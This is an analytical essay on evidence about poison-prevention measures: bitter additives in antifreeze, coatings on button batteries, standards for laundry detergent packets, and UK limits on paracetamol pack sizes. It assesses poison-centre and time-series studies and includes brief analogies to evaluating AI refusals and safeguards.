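*The impact of bittering agents on suicidal ingestions of antifreeze* (White, Litovitz and colleagues, 2008) used national poison centre data to compare 130 suicidal ingestions in two states after they had passed bittering laws with 3,493 from places or periods without such a law. The frequency of ingestions did not change. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how much people drank, how often they needed intensive care or an antidote, or how they fared.

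With only 130 cases in the bittered group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. In the later national data, about a quarter of intentional exposures had a major effect or ended in death. At that rate, about 31 such cases would be expected among the 130. A true reduction of a fifth would mean about six fewer, a difference well within the range of chance, though the study would probably have detected a reduction of half.

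The same researchers also compared 232 ingestions by children under five after the laws in Oregon and California with 6,218 from places or periods without such a law. According to National Capital Poison Center's *Taste changes don't stop poisonings*, children in both groups swallowed about the same amount, were equally likely to need hospital care or an antidote, and did equally well medically, and none died.

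The finding about the amount swallowed is the hardest for supporters to explain, because laboratory tests predicted that bittering would reduce it. The reason may be that the researchers compared medians. If the typical child takes one sip of antifreeze and stops, bitterness could still deter the occasional child who would have kept drinking, but the median would barely change. Callers also often have to guess how much a child drank.

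### The national study, and what people really drank

Jobson and colleagues compared antifreeze exposures from 2006 to 2013 in the 17 states with a bittering law with those in the other 33 states and the District of Columbia. For this comparison, they counted only cases in which antifreeze had entered someone's mouth. They found no significant difference in total ingestions, accidental ingestions, ingestions by young children, or deaths and major effects.

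The researchers did find significantly more intentional ingestions in the states with a law, but their comparison doesn't support describing this as an increase. It can show that one group of states has a higher rate than the other, but not that the law raised the rate. Sparsely populated states had more antifreeze exposures per head, for example, so the mix of states in each group matters. The result (p = 0.034) was also one of several comparisons, and it would not have been significant after the correction for multiple testing that the researchers applied elsewhere in the paper. It gives no reason to think that bittering encourages people to drink antifreeze.

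Deaths and major effects from antifreeze fell nationally over the same eight years, so a study comparing a single state before and after its new law might easily have attributed a decline there to the bittering agent.

All of these comparisons are weakened by sorting cases by the law in force rather than by whether the antifreeze was bittered. A household can keep antifreeze for years, so some people in states with a law must have drunk an old, unbittered product. Some people elsewhere may have drunk a bittered one. Jeffrey Bye, a vice president of Prestone, the largest American antifreeze brand, told the Senate Commerce Committee that his company shipped to retailers' distribution centres and had "no way of tightly controlling that on a state-by-state basis". After the makers' agreement of December 2012, the comparison group was supposed to get bittered antifreeze too, but this affects only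 the last year of the data.

This kind of mixing makes a real effect look smaller than it is. If half of the people in the bittered group drank plain antifreeze, a safeguard that cut severe poisonings by 40% would appear to cut them by 20%. So the field studies cannot rule out a small benefit. A large one seems less likely, since three sets of researchers found no benefit in children and two found none in suicidal adults.

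The National Capital Poison Center describes a four-year-old girl who swallowed a potentially lethal amount of antifreeze known to contain a high concentration of denatonium. She was drowsy and limp within an hour but recovered after treatment with fomepizole. One case can't show how often bitterness fails, but it does show that a small child can drink a dangerous amount of a bittered product.

### Why a good test result did not reduce harm

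The laboratory and field studies can both be right, because the laboratory tests measured how much a toddler drinks from a cup, while most of the harm from antifreeze has other causes.

Bitterness is irrelevant to anyone who does not swallow the antifreeze. More than a third of the accidental exposures that Jobson and colleagues counted were recorded as occurring by a route other than the mouth. Adults accounted for at least two-thirds of the accidents, though the campaign for bittering focused on children and pets.

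Children who swallowed antifreeze rarely came to serious harm. The national data include 49 people under 18 who died or suffered a major effect after an accidental exposure, or about six a year. The true figure is probably higher, because many cases had no known outcome. Oregon has a little over 1% of the American population, so at that rate it could expect one such case every decade or so. Even if bittering had prevented half of the national cases, that would have been only about three fewer a year.

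Most of the severe cases and 144 of the 154 deaths were intentional. Jobson and colleagues suggest that people who intend to harm themselves may drink a large quantity of antifreeze however bad it tastes. White and colleagues found no sign that people drank less, although a vile taste might in theory interrupt some impulsive suicide attempts.

The case of aerosol dusters is similar. These are cans of compressed gas for cleaning keyboards, and some people inhale the gas as a drug. CPSC's *Petition Requesting Rulemaking on Duster Aerosol Products* (2021) describes a request that manufacturers add a bittering agent other than denatonium. CPSC's *Banned Hazardous Substances* (2024) instead proposes to ban dusters containing more than a very small quantity of either of two gases. The agency knew of more than 1,000 deaths in ten years. For users who want the product's effect, the regulator preferred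 removing the hazard to making the product taste worse.

A count of the dangerous requests an AI model declines is the same kind of evidence as the orange juice study. The count can be accurate and still be a poor guide to harm if the people who would cause the harm do not react to a refusal as expected.

### Pets, and the agreement of 2012

Supporters of bittering had a reasonable case before the field data came in, and some of it still holds. Adding denatonium to antifreeze costs very little, two or three cents a gallon according to the mayor of Albuquerque, which passed its own rule after antifreeze killed a local dog called Scooby. The National Safety Council made a modest claim, supporting its use in products of mild to moderate toxicity "in an attempt only to mitigate the severity" of a poisoning. Others were less careful. A year after the Oregon review came out, Senator Mark Pryor,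 who co-sponsored the national bill, called bittering a solution "that we already know will work".

Much of the support came from people who wanted to protect animals. Dogs and cats lap up spilled antifreeze, and estimates of the number poisoned each year run from 10,000 to 90,000, according to dvm360's *Antifreeze manufacturers agree to add bittering agent to make products unpalatable* (2012). A range that wide means nobody has a proper count. Kathy McCoy, a New Mexico legislator who had lost her own dog to antifreeze, told the Senate hearing that she could not give a number because owners do not usually report these deaths.

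Nobody seems to know whether bittering has helped pets. Jobson and colleagues write that it made no difference to animals in Oregon and California, but the studies they cite were about children and suicidal adults. Gibbs, Winnig and colleagues (2022) give some reason to doubt that it helps dogs. In *Bitter taste sensitivity in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)*, they tested dogs' bitter receptors in cell cultures and found that only one responded to denatonium, at a concentration more than 10,000 times higher than the most sensitive human receptor needs.

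The researchers then gave 76 dogs a choice between plain water and water containing denatonium, at a concentration within the range the Senate bill specified for antifreeze. The bitterness deterred the dogs, though the researchers thought a higher concentration might work better. A dog in a garage has a different choice, because antifreeze is sweet and there may be no plain water beside it.

Manufacturers had their own reasons for agreeing. Prestone opposed the early state laws, partly because, Bye said, the company had no expertise in whether bittering agents worked or were safe in the long run. By 2005 eight more states were considering slightly different bills, and following different rules in each state would have been expensive. Prestone therefore supported a single national law that would also make suppliers of the bittering agent liable for any problems with it. Congress never passed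 such a law, but in December 2012 the industry's trade association and the Humane Society Legislative Fund announced that manufacturers would voluntarily add the agent in all 50 states.

By that time, the studies of children and of suicidal adults had been in print for at least three years. The decision still makes sense for a company that wants to use one formula and keep good relations with animal lovers at a cost of a few cents, but it is weak evidence that bittering protects people.

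The greater danger was that manufacturers might replace child-resistant caps, a better safeguard, with bittering agents. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the CPSC had told manufacturers not to do this, just as California was preparing to let makers of some toxic products choose between the two.

### Bitter batteries

Manufacturers have continued to add bittering agents to new products, including the film around liquid laundry packets. The most prominent recent use is on button batteries, the small discs that power remote controls and musical greeting cards. A battery lodged in a child's esophagus can cause severe burns within two hours. Duracell introduced a bitter coating in 2020, Energizer now has one too, and Panasonic planned to add one in 2026, according to Consumer Reports' *Safer Button Batteries Are Here. Why Are Deadly Ones Still Being Sold?*.

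A bittering agent suits a button battery better than antifreeze in one way, because a child who spits the battery out straight away has probably come to no harm. But one swallow is enough to cause harm, so the coating has to work before the child swallows at all. *A Review of Button Battery Ingestions in Children* says only that the coating would "hopefully" make children spit the battery out. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which worked with Duracell on a safety campaign, called such coatings an additional layer of safety. National Capital Poison Center's *Tape Button Batteries Before Disposing of Them* says there is not yet enough data to tell whether they reduce injuries.

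The available counts do not settle the question. *July 1, 2023 to June 30, 2024 Annual Report* (Banerji and Hoyte, 2024) gives figures from American poison centres and from a national hotline for swallowed batteries. The centres recorded 2,572 disc battery ingestions in the year to June 2024, 7.6% fewer than the year before. Banerji and Hoyte attribute the longer-term decline to fewer calls in general and to public awareness campaigns.

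The report does not separate coated batteries from uncoated ones. The coating is on lithium cells, and exposures the hotline could identify as involving them rose from 106 in 2019 to 148 in 2022, then fell to 103 in 2023. But hundreds of cases each year involved a battery of unknown type, including the one death and all three major injuries in the hotline's latest year of data. To find out whether the coating works, researchers will need hospitals to record the brand of the batteries they remove.

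In March 2026, Energizer began selling a button battery in the United States with a titanium alloy meant to prevent burns. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Child-protective button battery reduces tissue injury but does not change emergency management* (2026) reports that it caused much less visible damage than ordinary batteries in tissue from dead pigs, although the tissue around it still became highly alkaline. Unlike a bitter coating, the new design could help a child who has already swallowed the battery. This is also a laboratory result, and the researchers say further studies are needed to show whether children fare better.

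## Design standards for liquid laundry packets

Liquid laundry packets are single-dose pouches of concentrated detergent that went on sale widely in the United States in early 2012. Within months, poison centres were warning parents about them. By the end of 2016, manufacturers had given nearly every brand an opaque, harder-to-open container, a bitter film and a new warning label. About as many young children got hold of packets as before, but far fewer became seriously ill. The new design did little to protect adults with dementia, who account for most of the known deaths, or teenagers who bit into packets on purpose.

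### Why packets did more harm than ordinary detergent

Injury researcher Gary Smith said in Healio's *Young kids’ exposure to laundry detergent packets decreases* (2019) that packets look like candy or food to small children. Manufacturers first sold them in containers that were not child-resistant. The film has to dissolve in a washing machine, so it also weakens in a wet mouth or hand. A child who bites or squeezes a packet can burst it and get concentrated liquid in the throat or eyes. Injuries have included vomiting, trouble breathing, loss of consciousness and burns to the surface of the eye.

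*Impact of product safety changes on accidental exposures to liquid laundry packets* (2020) cites figures from 2013 and 2014 showing that a child's odds of hospital admission were five times as high after exposure to a packet as after exposure to ordinary laundry detergent, and the odds of a serious outcome were eight times as high. The packets' higher concentration is a likely cause, but Nationwide Children's Hospital's *New Study Finds Only a Modest Decrease in Exposure to Laundry Detergent* (2019) noted that researchers did not fully understand why packets were more toxic. That made a safer liquid hard to design, and the new rules covered the container, the film and the label instead.

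### What the rules require

The European Union adopted binding rules in December 2014 that applied to manufacturers from June 2015 (European Commission, 2015). The American standard, F3159, is voluntary and comes from ASTM International, an organisation where companies, officials and other interested groups agree on technical specifications. ASTM's *Standard Safety Specification for Liquid Laundry Packets* (2015) adopts the European requirements for the film, so the European and American rules set the same tests for the packets themselves.

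The container, closure and label are meant to keep children from touching the packets. The container must be opaque so that the packets inside don't attract toddlers. The label tells adults to keep the container closed and out of reach. The closure must be difficult for children to open, and manufacturers can meet this requirement in any of six ways. One is to pass the federal test for child-resistant packaging. Others include wrapping each packet separately, using a closure that takes two coordinated movements, and requiring more strength than most children have. The five alternatives to the federal test don't explicitly require a panel of children to try the finished package.

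The European rule for closures is also loose. It requires that opening them take both hands and some strength, but gives no figure. In 2015 guidance that ASTM reprints, the European industry acknowledged that no performance standard existed for closures that merely impede children.

The film is meant to protect a child who already has the packet. It must contain an unpleasant agent, usually a bitter one, that makes a person reject the packet within six seconds. It must also hold its contents for at least 30 seconds in water at 20°C and withstand a compression of 300 newtons, roughly the weight of 30 kilograms. If everything works, the child spits out the packet well before the film gives way. The real margin is probably smaller, because a mouth is warmer than the test water and a child may bite the packet. Still, a bitter agent is better placed here than in antifreeze, because the child tastes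 the film before the liquid.

The industry tested a bitter film on young adults because it considered testing it on children unethical. It reasoned that children taste bitterness more keenly and would react at least as fast. At one concentration, the median time to rejection was under six seconds, and adding more of the bitter agent did not shorten it. Because this is a median, up to half of the volunteers could have taken longer than six seconds.

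### As many exposures, but fewer serious injuries

*Safety Interventions and Liquid Laundry Detergent Packet Exposures* (Gaw, Spiller and colleagues, 2019) covers calls to American poison centres from 2012 to 2017. Reported exposures rose from 263 per million children under six in 2012 to 558 in 2015, then fell 18% by 2017, according to Kids In Danger's *New AAP Study on Laundry Detergent Packet Ingestions* (2019). About 6% of exposures in this age group had a serious outcome.

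Packet sales grew from about 2.1 billion in the year to June 2013 to 4.9 billion in 2018, so more children probably had packets within reach. *Impact of product safety changes on accidental exposures to liquid laundry packets* took this growth into account when comparing accidental exposures in the year to June 2013 with those in 2017 and 2018, when nearly all packets on sale met the standard. Some of the yearly numbers below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

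| Children under six | Year to June 2013 | Yearly average, 2017–2018 | Change in number | Change per packet sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported exposures | 10,229 | 10,103 | −1% | −57% |
| Seen at a hospital or other health facility | about 4,200 | about 3,400 | −20% | −65% |
| Admitted | about 460 | about 190 | −58% | −81% |
| Major effect or death | about 60 | 10 to 15 | about −80% | −91% |

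The American Cleaning Institute, the manufacturers' trade association, funded this study. The figures per packet overstate the standard's effect if the extra packets went mostly to homes without small children, and the researchers did not know how many did. A hospital can also see as many children as before even when the rate per packet falls.

The fall in severe cases is more convincing because it appears without any adjustment for sales. Researchers who consider the standard too weak found it too, in a later study described in Nationwide Children's Hospital's *New Study Finds Liquid Laundry Detergent Packet Exposure Burden among Young Children* (2024). Between 2014 and 2018, the number of more serious outcomes among children under six fell by 44% and hospital admissions fell by 69%. Some of this may reflect changes in medical practice, since poison centres probably got better at judging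 which children could safely stay at home. But that is unlikely to explain most of such a large fall.

Gregory Rodgers, the CPSC economist who had studied aspirin caps, evaluated the packet standard with an interrupted time series in *Evaluation of the impact of the voluntary safety standard* (2021). After adjusting for sales and season, he estimated that the standard reduced the rate of reported exposures by 29% and the rate of medically treated exposures by 37%. The 29% is about half the 57% from the simple before-and-after comparison. Rodgers thought his estimates might be too low because manufacturers had already improved some packaging before the standard came out.

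Emergency department records show a similar pattern. *Liquid Laundry Packets Post-Implementation Period Report Through 2018* (Tark, 2019) estimated that 4,200 children under five went to emergency departments because of packets in the year to June 2013, and 3,300 in 2018. The change in the rate per child was not statistically significant, but the rate per packet sold fell by about two-thirds. Hospitals admitted or transferred 12% of these children in the earlier period and 4% in 2018. *Impact of the Voluntary Safety Standard for Liquid Laundry Packets* (Hanway and Rodgers, 2020) estimated that the injury rate fell by 49% to 62% after accounting for growing use.

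The decline in exposures seems to have stalled since then. The poison centres' rate for under-sixes was 393 per million in 2018, 459 in 2020 and 427 in 2022, still about a quarter below the 2015 peak. In HealthDay's *Danger at Home*, the American Cleaning Institute says accidental exposures in this age group fell 12% between 2012 and 2024. If the starting point was about 10,200 a year, that implies roughly 9,000 in 2024, much the same as in 2018. America's Poison Centers' *Laundry Pod Safety* reports 2,240 cases among children five and younger in the first three months of 2024, about the same pace.

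The latest hospital figures are less precise. Bragg estimated that emergency departments treated 2,900 children under five for packet poisonings in 2022, with a margin of error from 1,700 to 4,100, and considered the 2023 estimate too unstable to publish. Every year since 2013, packets have been among the ten products that sent the most children under five to emergency departments for poisoning.

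### Which change made the difference

Manufacturers phased in the new features over overlapping periods. The leading American maker began changing its packets and packaging in 2013, and by June of that year about 60% of the packets on sale had an opaque container, a revised label or both. The "before" period in these studies therefore already included some of the changes. Latches, films and labels then changed over the next three and a half years, while parents were hearing more about the danger. Poison centres, the CDC and the CPSC had issued public warnings in 2012, and paediatricians ran awareness campaigns.

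Researchers could not calculate separate rates for each product, so they could not have tested the bitter film, or any other part of the standard, by comparing brands that adopted it at different times. Rebecca McAdams, who led a study of emergency department visits up to 2022, said only that the decline after 2015 "may be due to" the safety measures, according to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Study Finds Household Cleaning Products Remain a Leading Source of Child Injury* (2026). If an AI company updates a model's refusals, filter and account checks in the same month, the effect of each safeguard is equally hard to evaluate.

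In the poison centre data, the share of exposures that involved swallowing fell from 90% in the first year to 82% in 2017 and 2018, while the share involving the eyes rose from 13% to 23%. *Pediatric injuries and poisonings associated with detergent packets* (Zutrauen, Cheesman and McFaull, 2024) found a similar pattern in Canadian emergency departments. As a proportion of all recorded cases, poisonings from detergent packets fell by 15% a year between 2015 and 2022, but eye injuries from the packets rose by an average of 17% a year between 2012 and 2022.

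The split suggests that the bitter film helped, because a film can only discourage swallowing, whereas a better closure should prevent both kinds of injury. But a closure that mainly kept out the youngest children could produce the same pattern, because older children are more likely to squeeze a packet. The share of American exposures involving children under two fell from 41% to 32%. Among the Canadian five- to nine-year-olds, squeezing or breaking a packet caused 73% of the injuries.

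Smith and other researchers at Nationwide Children's Hospital say exposures fell less than hoped partly because the standard allows six options for closures. They want every container to pass the federal test and every packet to have its own child-resistant wrapper. Their explanation is plausible, given the record of child-resistant caps, but none of these studies compares containers that pass the federal test with containers that use one of the other options. ASTM reapproved the standard in 2022 without substantially changing its scope.

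### Adults with dementia

Young children account for nearly nine in ten reported exposures, but most of the known deaths were of adults. Tark lists 11 deaths up to the end of 2018, including those of two children under two, both in 2013. Of the nine adults, six had Alzheimer's disease or another dementia, and a seventh reportedly lacked full mental capacity. The later poison centre study counted nine deaths, all of adults, seven of them over 70. These counts may well be incomplete, since the CPSC can list only the deaths it hears about.

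Consumer Reports' *Liquid Laundry Detergent Pods Pose Lethal Risk* describes a 67-year-old man in Ohio with dementia who found a new pouch of packets on a kitchen counter, opened its zip-style closure, ate some and died the same day. A simple zip does not count as a two-step closure under the ASTM standard, but a more secure closure might not have saved him, because the standard's designers wanted closures that children cannot open but older adults can. One of the standard's six options sets the required force low enough for 95% of older adults to manage.

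The other measures depend on abilities that dementia can take away. A warning label does not help someone who cannot understand it, and an opaque tub does not help once a person has opened it and mistaken the contents for sweets. If sensitivity to bitterness also declines with age, as the industry argued, a bitter film that repels a 25-year-old in six seconds could take longer to repel an 80-year-old.

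Nationwide Children's Hospital says experts recommend ordinary detergent instead of packets for homes with children under six or adults with dementia. Switching removes the packets from the home and still gets clothes clean. But the advice relies on families knowing about the danger, which most publicity has associated with toddlers rather than adults with dementia.

### Teenagers and the 2018 craze

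In early 2018, teenagers began deliberately eating packets and posting videos of it online, according to America's Poison Centers' *Laundry Detergent Packets*. Reported exposures among adolescents had already risen from 4.1 per million in 2014 to 7.6 in 2017, then jumped to 19.4 in 2018. Even then, the adolescent rate was about a twentieth of the rate among children under six.

The standard was unlikely to stop teenagers from eating packets on a dare. They can open the container and know what is inside, and a disgusting taste may even make the dare more attractive. The film might still have limited how much some of them swallowed, but the exposure rate does not measure that.

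The craze does not explain all deliberate ingestion. The Canadian hospitals recorded 22 cases of self-harm with laundry packets between 2011 and 2023, all among people aged 10 to 17. Sixteen of these occurred in 2020 or later, and none of the hospitals' case descriptions mentioned the online trend. A young person in distress may have little in common with one performing for friends, but poison centre data can list both cases as intentional exposures.

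Exposures among older people were rising before the craze and kept rising after it. Among everyone aged six and over, the rate nearly quadrupled, from 1.5 per million in 2012 to 5.5 in 2017. Among adults alone, it rose from 1.7 in 2014 to 4.2 in 2022. Growing sales probably explain part of this, but the number of packets sold only slightly more than doubled between the year to June 2013 and 2017.

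## Limits on how much paracetamol a shop may sell

Paracetamol, known in the United States as acetaminophen, is the most common drug taken in overdose in England. Since September 1998, British law has limited the number of tablets in a pack. The limit is meant to protect teenagers and adults who harm themselves deliberately, whereas child-resistant caps and bitter films mainly protect small children. Paracetamol deaths fell after the law took effect, but researchers still disagree about how much of the fall it caused. Overdoses remain very common.

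### The rules of 1998

Before the law, pharmacies could sell packs of any size, and other shops could sell packs of up to 24 tablets. The law limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. It set similar limits for aspirin so that people would not switch to it.

The law limited the size of a pack much more tightly than the size of a purchase. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007) reports that a customer could still buy up to 100 tablets at once without a prescription, though manufacturers and retailers voluntarily agreed to a limit of 32. In later guidance, the medicines regulator asks ordinary shops to sell no more than two packs at a time.

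According to Hawton, Simkin and colleagues (2004) in *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, the main aim of the limits was to reduce the stock of painkillers in people's homes. It is unclear whether this happened. The average pack of paracetamol shrank from 35 tablets to 24, but shops sold more packs, and total sales rose from 520 million tablets in 1996–97 to 580 million in 2001–02. If families bought smaller packs more often, they may still have had fewer tablets at home at any one time, but sales figures can't show that.

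### Short deliberation and tablets already at home

The case for smaller packs came partly from interviews with people who had survived a paracetamol overdose. Many said they had acted on impulse and used medicine that was already in the house. *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) reports a later round of interviews with 60 patients at an Oxford hospital who had taken fairly large overdoses. Half had acted within an hour of first thinking about it, and a quarter within 15 minutes. Only seven had considered it for more than a week. That short interval is the reason to hope that a small obstacle could save a life, and it also matters for how chatbots answer people in crisis.

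More than half of the patients had taken every tablet they had, which suggests that a smaller supply would have meant a smaller overdose. But 52 of the 58 who answered the question said they would still have overdosed on paracetamol if the packs had contained fewer tablets. These findings are compatible because a smaller pack may reduce the size of an overdose even if it doesn't prevent one.

Brand, Bale and colleagues (2024), in *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England*, asked 127 patients at the same hospital how they had got their tablets. Most of the patients were female and under 25, and 77% had used only tablets that were already at home. In the earlier interviews, 53% had used tablets from home, but those interviews excluded smaller overdoses. The 22 people who had bought all their tablets for the overdose took about twice as many on average as those who used a household supply,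 and scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent. Among patients who had bought at least some of their tablets for the overdose, 71% needed the antidote, compared with 43% of the rest.

The limit therefore affects the most impulsive people only indirectly, by restricting how much somebody in the household could buy days or weeks earlier. The people who encounter it at the till tend to be more determined. Both studies depend on what patients remembered and were willing to say, and neither could include anyone who had died, so they may overstate how impulsive fatal overdoses are.

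### The fall in deaths

The best-known evidence for the law is *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, by Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013). They counted deaths in England and Wales from 1993 to 2009 among people aged ten and over who had taken paracetamol, either alone or with alcohol. They included deaths that coroners had recorded as suicide, and also those recorded as being of undetermined intent, because most of these are probably suicides.

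The study was an interrupted time series, with 23 quarters of data from before the law and 45 from after it. After the law, deaths averaged 17 fewer per quarter than projected (95% confidence interval 9 to 25), a 43% reduction. That amounts to 765 fewer deaths over eleven and a quarter years, or 990 when accidental poisonings are included.

The estimated 43% reduction depends on the projection. Deaths had been rising slowly before the law, so the projected number kept rising. The researchers compared it with the trend in actual deaths at the midpoint of the later period, which meant projecting more than five years ahead from less than six years of data. They also tried a more conservative method, which assumed that deaths would have stayed at the level the earlier trend had reached in September 1998. This gave a reduction of 35%, or roughly 550 deaths. Most of the estimated reduction therefore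 remains without the assumption that deaths would have kept rising.

The result also depends on the starting date. Manufacturers began changing their packs in January 1998, nine months before the law required it. When the researchers moved the start of the intervention to that month, they still found a significant reduction in deaths over the following years, but no sudden drop. Gradual changes such as better hospital care can't easily explain a sudden drop, so without one the law's effect is harder to distinguish from everything else that was changing. The law may still have worked, since a gradual switch to smaller packs could cause a gradual decline.

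The evidence on liver transplants is weaker. Severe paracetamol poisoning can destroy the liver, and the researchers estimated that transplant registrations due to such poisoning were 61% lower than projected, at seven per quarter instead of 18. But they had less than four years of data from before the limits, and the reduction was not significant under the conservative method. Actual transplants did not fall significantly either.

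Figures from the 2004 study suggest that much of the 61% comes from the projection. Nearly all the liver units in England and Scotland took part. Together they listed an average of 43 patients a year for transplant in the two years before the law and 30 a year in the four years after it, a fall of 30%. The two studies covered slightly different populations, but 43 a year is about 11 per quarter, well below the projected 18.

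The larger figure, 61%, applies only to registrations for liver transplants, but two sources misreport it. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* (Ali, Radley and De Paoli, 2025) gives it as the reduction in both deaths and liver transplants, and even the summary by Gunnell and colleagues describes it as a fall in transplants.

### Were other deaths falling too?

Morgan and colleagues had already asked whether paracetamol deaths fell faster than deaths from other causes. They used annual death rates for England and Wales from 1993 to 2004 and included people who had also taken other drugs. The paracetamol death rate rose from 8.1 per million in 1993 to 8.8 in 1997, then fell to 5.3 by 2004. Their model showed a clear drop of about 2.7 per million when the law came in.

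Morgan and colleagues then compared paracetamol deaths with deaths from aspirin, antidepressants, and medicines that combine paracetamol with another drug, and with suicides that did not involve drugs. For each comparison, they divided the other death rate by the paracetamol death rate, so the ratio would have risen after the law if paracetamol deaths had fallen faster. The ratios for aspirin and antidepressants did not change significantly. They concluded that there was little evidence that the law had made paracetamol deaths fall faster than deaths from other drugs or other kinds of suicide.

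Their results are more mixed than that conclusion. The ratios for combination medicines and for suicides without drugs jumped when the law came in, so paracetamol deaths had fallen further than either, although deaths from the combination medicines later declined faster. Aspirin was a poor comparison because the law also limited aspirin packs, so deaths from both drugs should have fallen together if the limits worked.

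In *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, Buckley and Gunnell (2007) made the point about aspirin and offered separate explanations for the other declines. Doctors had changed which antidepressants they prescribed, for example, and catalytic converters in cars had probably reduced suicides that did not involve drugs. Buckley and Gunnell also noted that failing to find a difference does not prove there was none, which is a serious limitation when a study has only six annual figures from before the law and six from after it. These objections hold up, although Gunnell was not neutral. He had already published on paracetamol poisoning with Hawton, and he later co-authored the 2013 study.

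Still, Morgan and colleagues were right to ask for a comparison. The 2013 study found that suicides and undetermined deaths from other drugs had also fallen, to 25% below their projected level. Adjusting for this barely changed the estimate for paracetamol, but the adjustment depends on how closely the two series moved together from quarter to quarter, and it may remove little of a shared long-term decline. If paracetamol deaths would have fallen 25% below their projection even without the law, the law would account for about seven fewer deaths per quarter rather than 17. This rough calculation may understate the law's effect, since the decline in other drug deaths had causes of its own, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of comparison.

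The same law seemingly had no benefit in Scotland. Bateman and Gorman, in *Legislation Restricting Paracetamol Sales and Patterns of Self-Harm and Death*, reported that paracetamol's share of in-hospital poisoning deaths rose by about a third after the limits came in. Its share of non-fatal poisonings also rose in nearly every group. They concluded that the law had not reduced deaths.

Two features of the Scottish data limit what we can conclude from them. Most deaths involving paracetamol were due to co-proxamol, a prescription combination that the pack limits did not affect. And a drug's share of deaths can rise because deaths from other drugs fall. Scotland also has only about a tenth of the population of England and Wales, so if the law had the effect there that Hawton and colleagues estimated for England and Wales, it would have prevented about seven deaths a year, which a study could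 easily miss. But the Scottish figures moved in the wrong direction, and nobody has convincingly explained why the same rules would work in England and Wales but not in Scotland.

The law probably prevented some deaths. Overdoses became smaller at the same time, as expected from the reasoning behind the law, and even the crude adjustment for other drugs leaves a reduction in deaths of about a quarter. The 43% estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. *Pack size and paracetamol overdose* (2014), a commentary in *Clinical Toxicology*, went further and concluded from recent research that the effects had been small.

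### Frequency and severity

The law seems to have made overdoses less severe without making them much rarer. In the five English hospitals that the 2004 study followed, paracetamol overdoses fell by 15% in the first year, but in the next two years they were no lower than before the law. Overdoses larger than a full pharmacy pack fell by 20% in the second and third years. Admissions to liver units for paracetamol poisoning dropped from 349 a year to 230.

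The longer record from Oxford is similar. The hospital there averaged 567 non-fatal paracetamol overdoses a year from 1993 to 1998 and 602 a year from 1999 to 2009. Judged only by the number of overdoses, the law would seem to have had no effect.

Paracetamol poisoning is still common. Casey, Geulayov and colleagues estimated in *Paracetamol self-poisoning* that English hospitals saw about 50,000 overdoses of paracetamol alone each year from 2011 to 2014, involving some 36,000 people. They extrapolated from three mainly urban areas, so the true figure could be quite different. Ali and colleagues reported that Scottish hospitals admitted about 5,800 people a year for paracetamol poisoning between 2010 and 2021, including accidental cases.

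Repeated overdoses help explain why the total is so hard to bring down. In *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, Chidiac, Buckley and colleagues (2026) found that of 15,472 people admitted to hospital in New South Wales, Australia, for intentional paracetamol poisoning, 22% returned after poisoning themselves with it again, most often within a year. They think pack limits may make overdoses less severe but are unlikely to prevent repetition, which probably has more to do with mental illness and substance use. People who survive an overdose because of pack limits therefore still need care afterwards.

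Some people switched to ibuprofen, another common painkiller, which the law did not cover. Ibuprofen overdoses rose by 27% in the second and third years. Few people died after taking it, and all of those who did had also taken other drugs, so this switch cannot have offset much of the fall in deaths. Total suicides in England and Wales also fell, so wholesale displacement to other methods is unlikely, though some people could still have switched.

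The law could also have harmed people taking paracetamol for pain, if they switched to painkillers that can make the stomach bleed. Gunnell and colleagues checked prescriptions and hospital admissions up to 2004. Prescriptions for those painkillers rose gradually, as they did for other painkillers, and the researchers found no convincing sign of extra bleeding. They had no figures for over-the-counter sales, where they would most expect a switch.

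### Whom the limit fails

A pack limit does little to stop someone who plans ahead. Hawton and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that a person intent on a large supply can buy from several shops. Nine of the 60 patients in the Oxford interviews said they had known about the limit and split their purchases. People can also build up a stockpile without meaning any harm, by buying a packet with the weekly shopping whether or not they have finished the last one.

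Casey and colleagues found that 24% of patients had taken more than two ordinary shop packs' worth of tablets. The figure was about a third among men and a fifth among women, and it rose with age. The limit therefore seems to constrain older men less than young women, who are the most likely to take a paracetamol overdose. About a quarter of patients had taken a whole number of packs, which suggests that pack size influences how much people take even when they use more than one pack.

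Poor enforcement weakens the limit further. Buckley and Gunnell cite a London study from three years after the law, in which 46% of overdose patients had bought harmful amounts in ways that went against the law's spirit. They suggest that deaths may have fallen only modestly because the law was poorly implemented, rather than because the idea was flawed. In the later Oxford interviews, ten patients had tried to buy more than 32 tablets at once, and four had succeeded.

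Ireland adopted a stricter rule in October 2001. Packs can contain at most 12 tablets in ordinary shops and 24 in pharmacies, and a shop may sell only one pack at a time. Gunnell and colleagues compared 3,509 overdoses in Ireland with 4,858 in six English hospitals between 2002 and 2007. The typical overdose was about the same size in both countries, because Irish patients used more packs, an average of 2.6 compared with 2.1 in England.

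Smaller packs may still help. Calls to Ireland's poison centre suggest that overdoses there became smaller in the two years after the law. But a limit on each sale adds little friction if cashiers ignore it, and researchers who visited Dublin shops could buy more than the legal limit in half of the pharmacies and most of the other outlets.

Other countries restrict who may sell paracetamol or who may buy it. Casey and colleagues describe how Sweden let shops other than pharmacies sell the drug from November 2009. Poisonings had been declining, but they rose by more than 40% by 2013, and Sweden went back to pharmacy-only sales in 2015. Denmark banned sales to under-18s, and poisonings with paracetamol and similar painkillers fell by 17% among those aged 10 to 17. An age limit can stop teenagers from buying more paracetamol, though they can still take what is already at home.

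### What the reviews say about means restriction

*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 systematic reviews covering 179 separate studies. It reports that limits on paracetamol packs reduced hospital admissions for self-poisoning but had mixed effects on deaths.

This seems to be the opposite of the long-term English pattern, probably because of the timing of the studies. The finding on admissions comes from an early review of 12 British studies, many of which covered only a year or two after the law. That was long enough to record the initial dip in overdoses, but too short to show it disappearing or to measure a change in deaths reliably. A later review linked the limits to fewer deaths.

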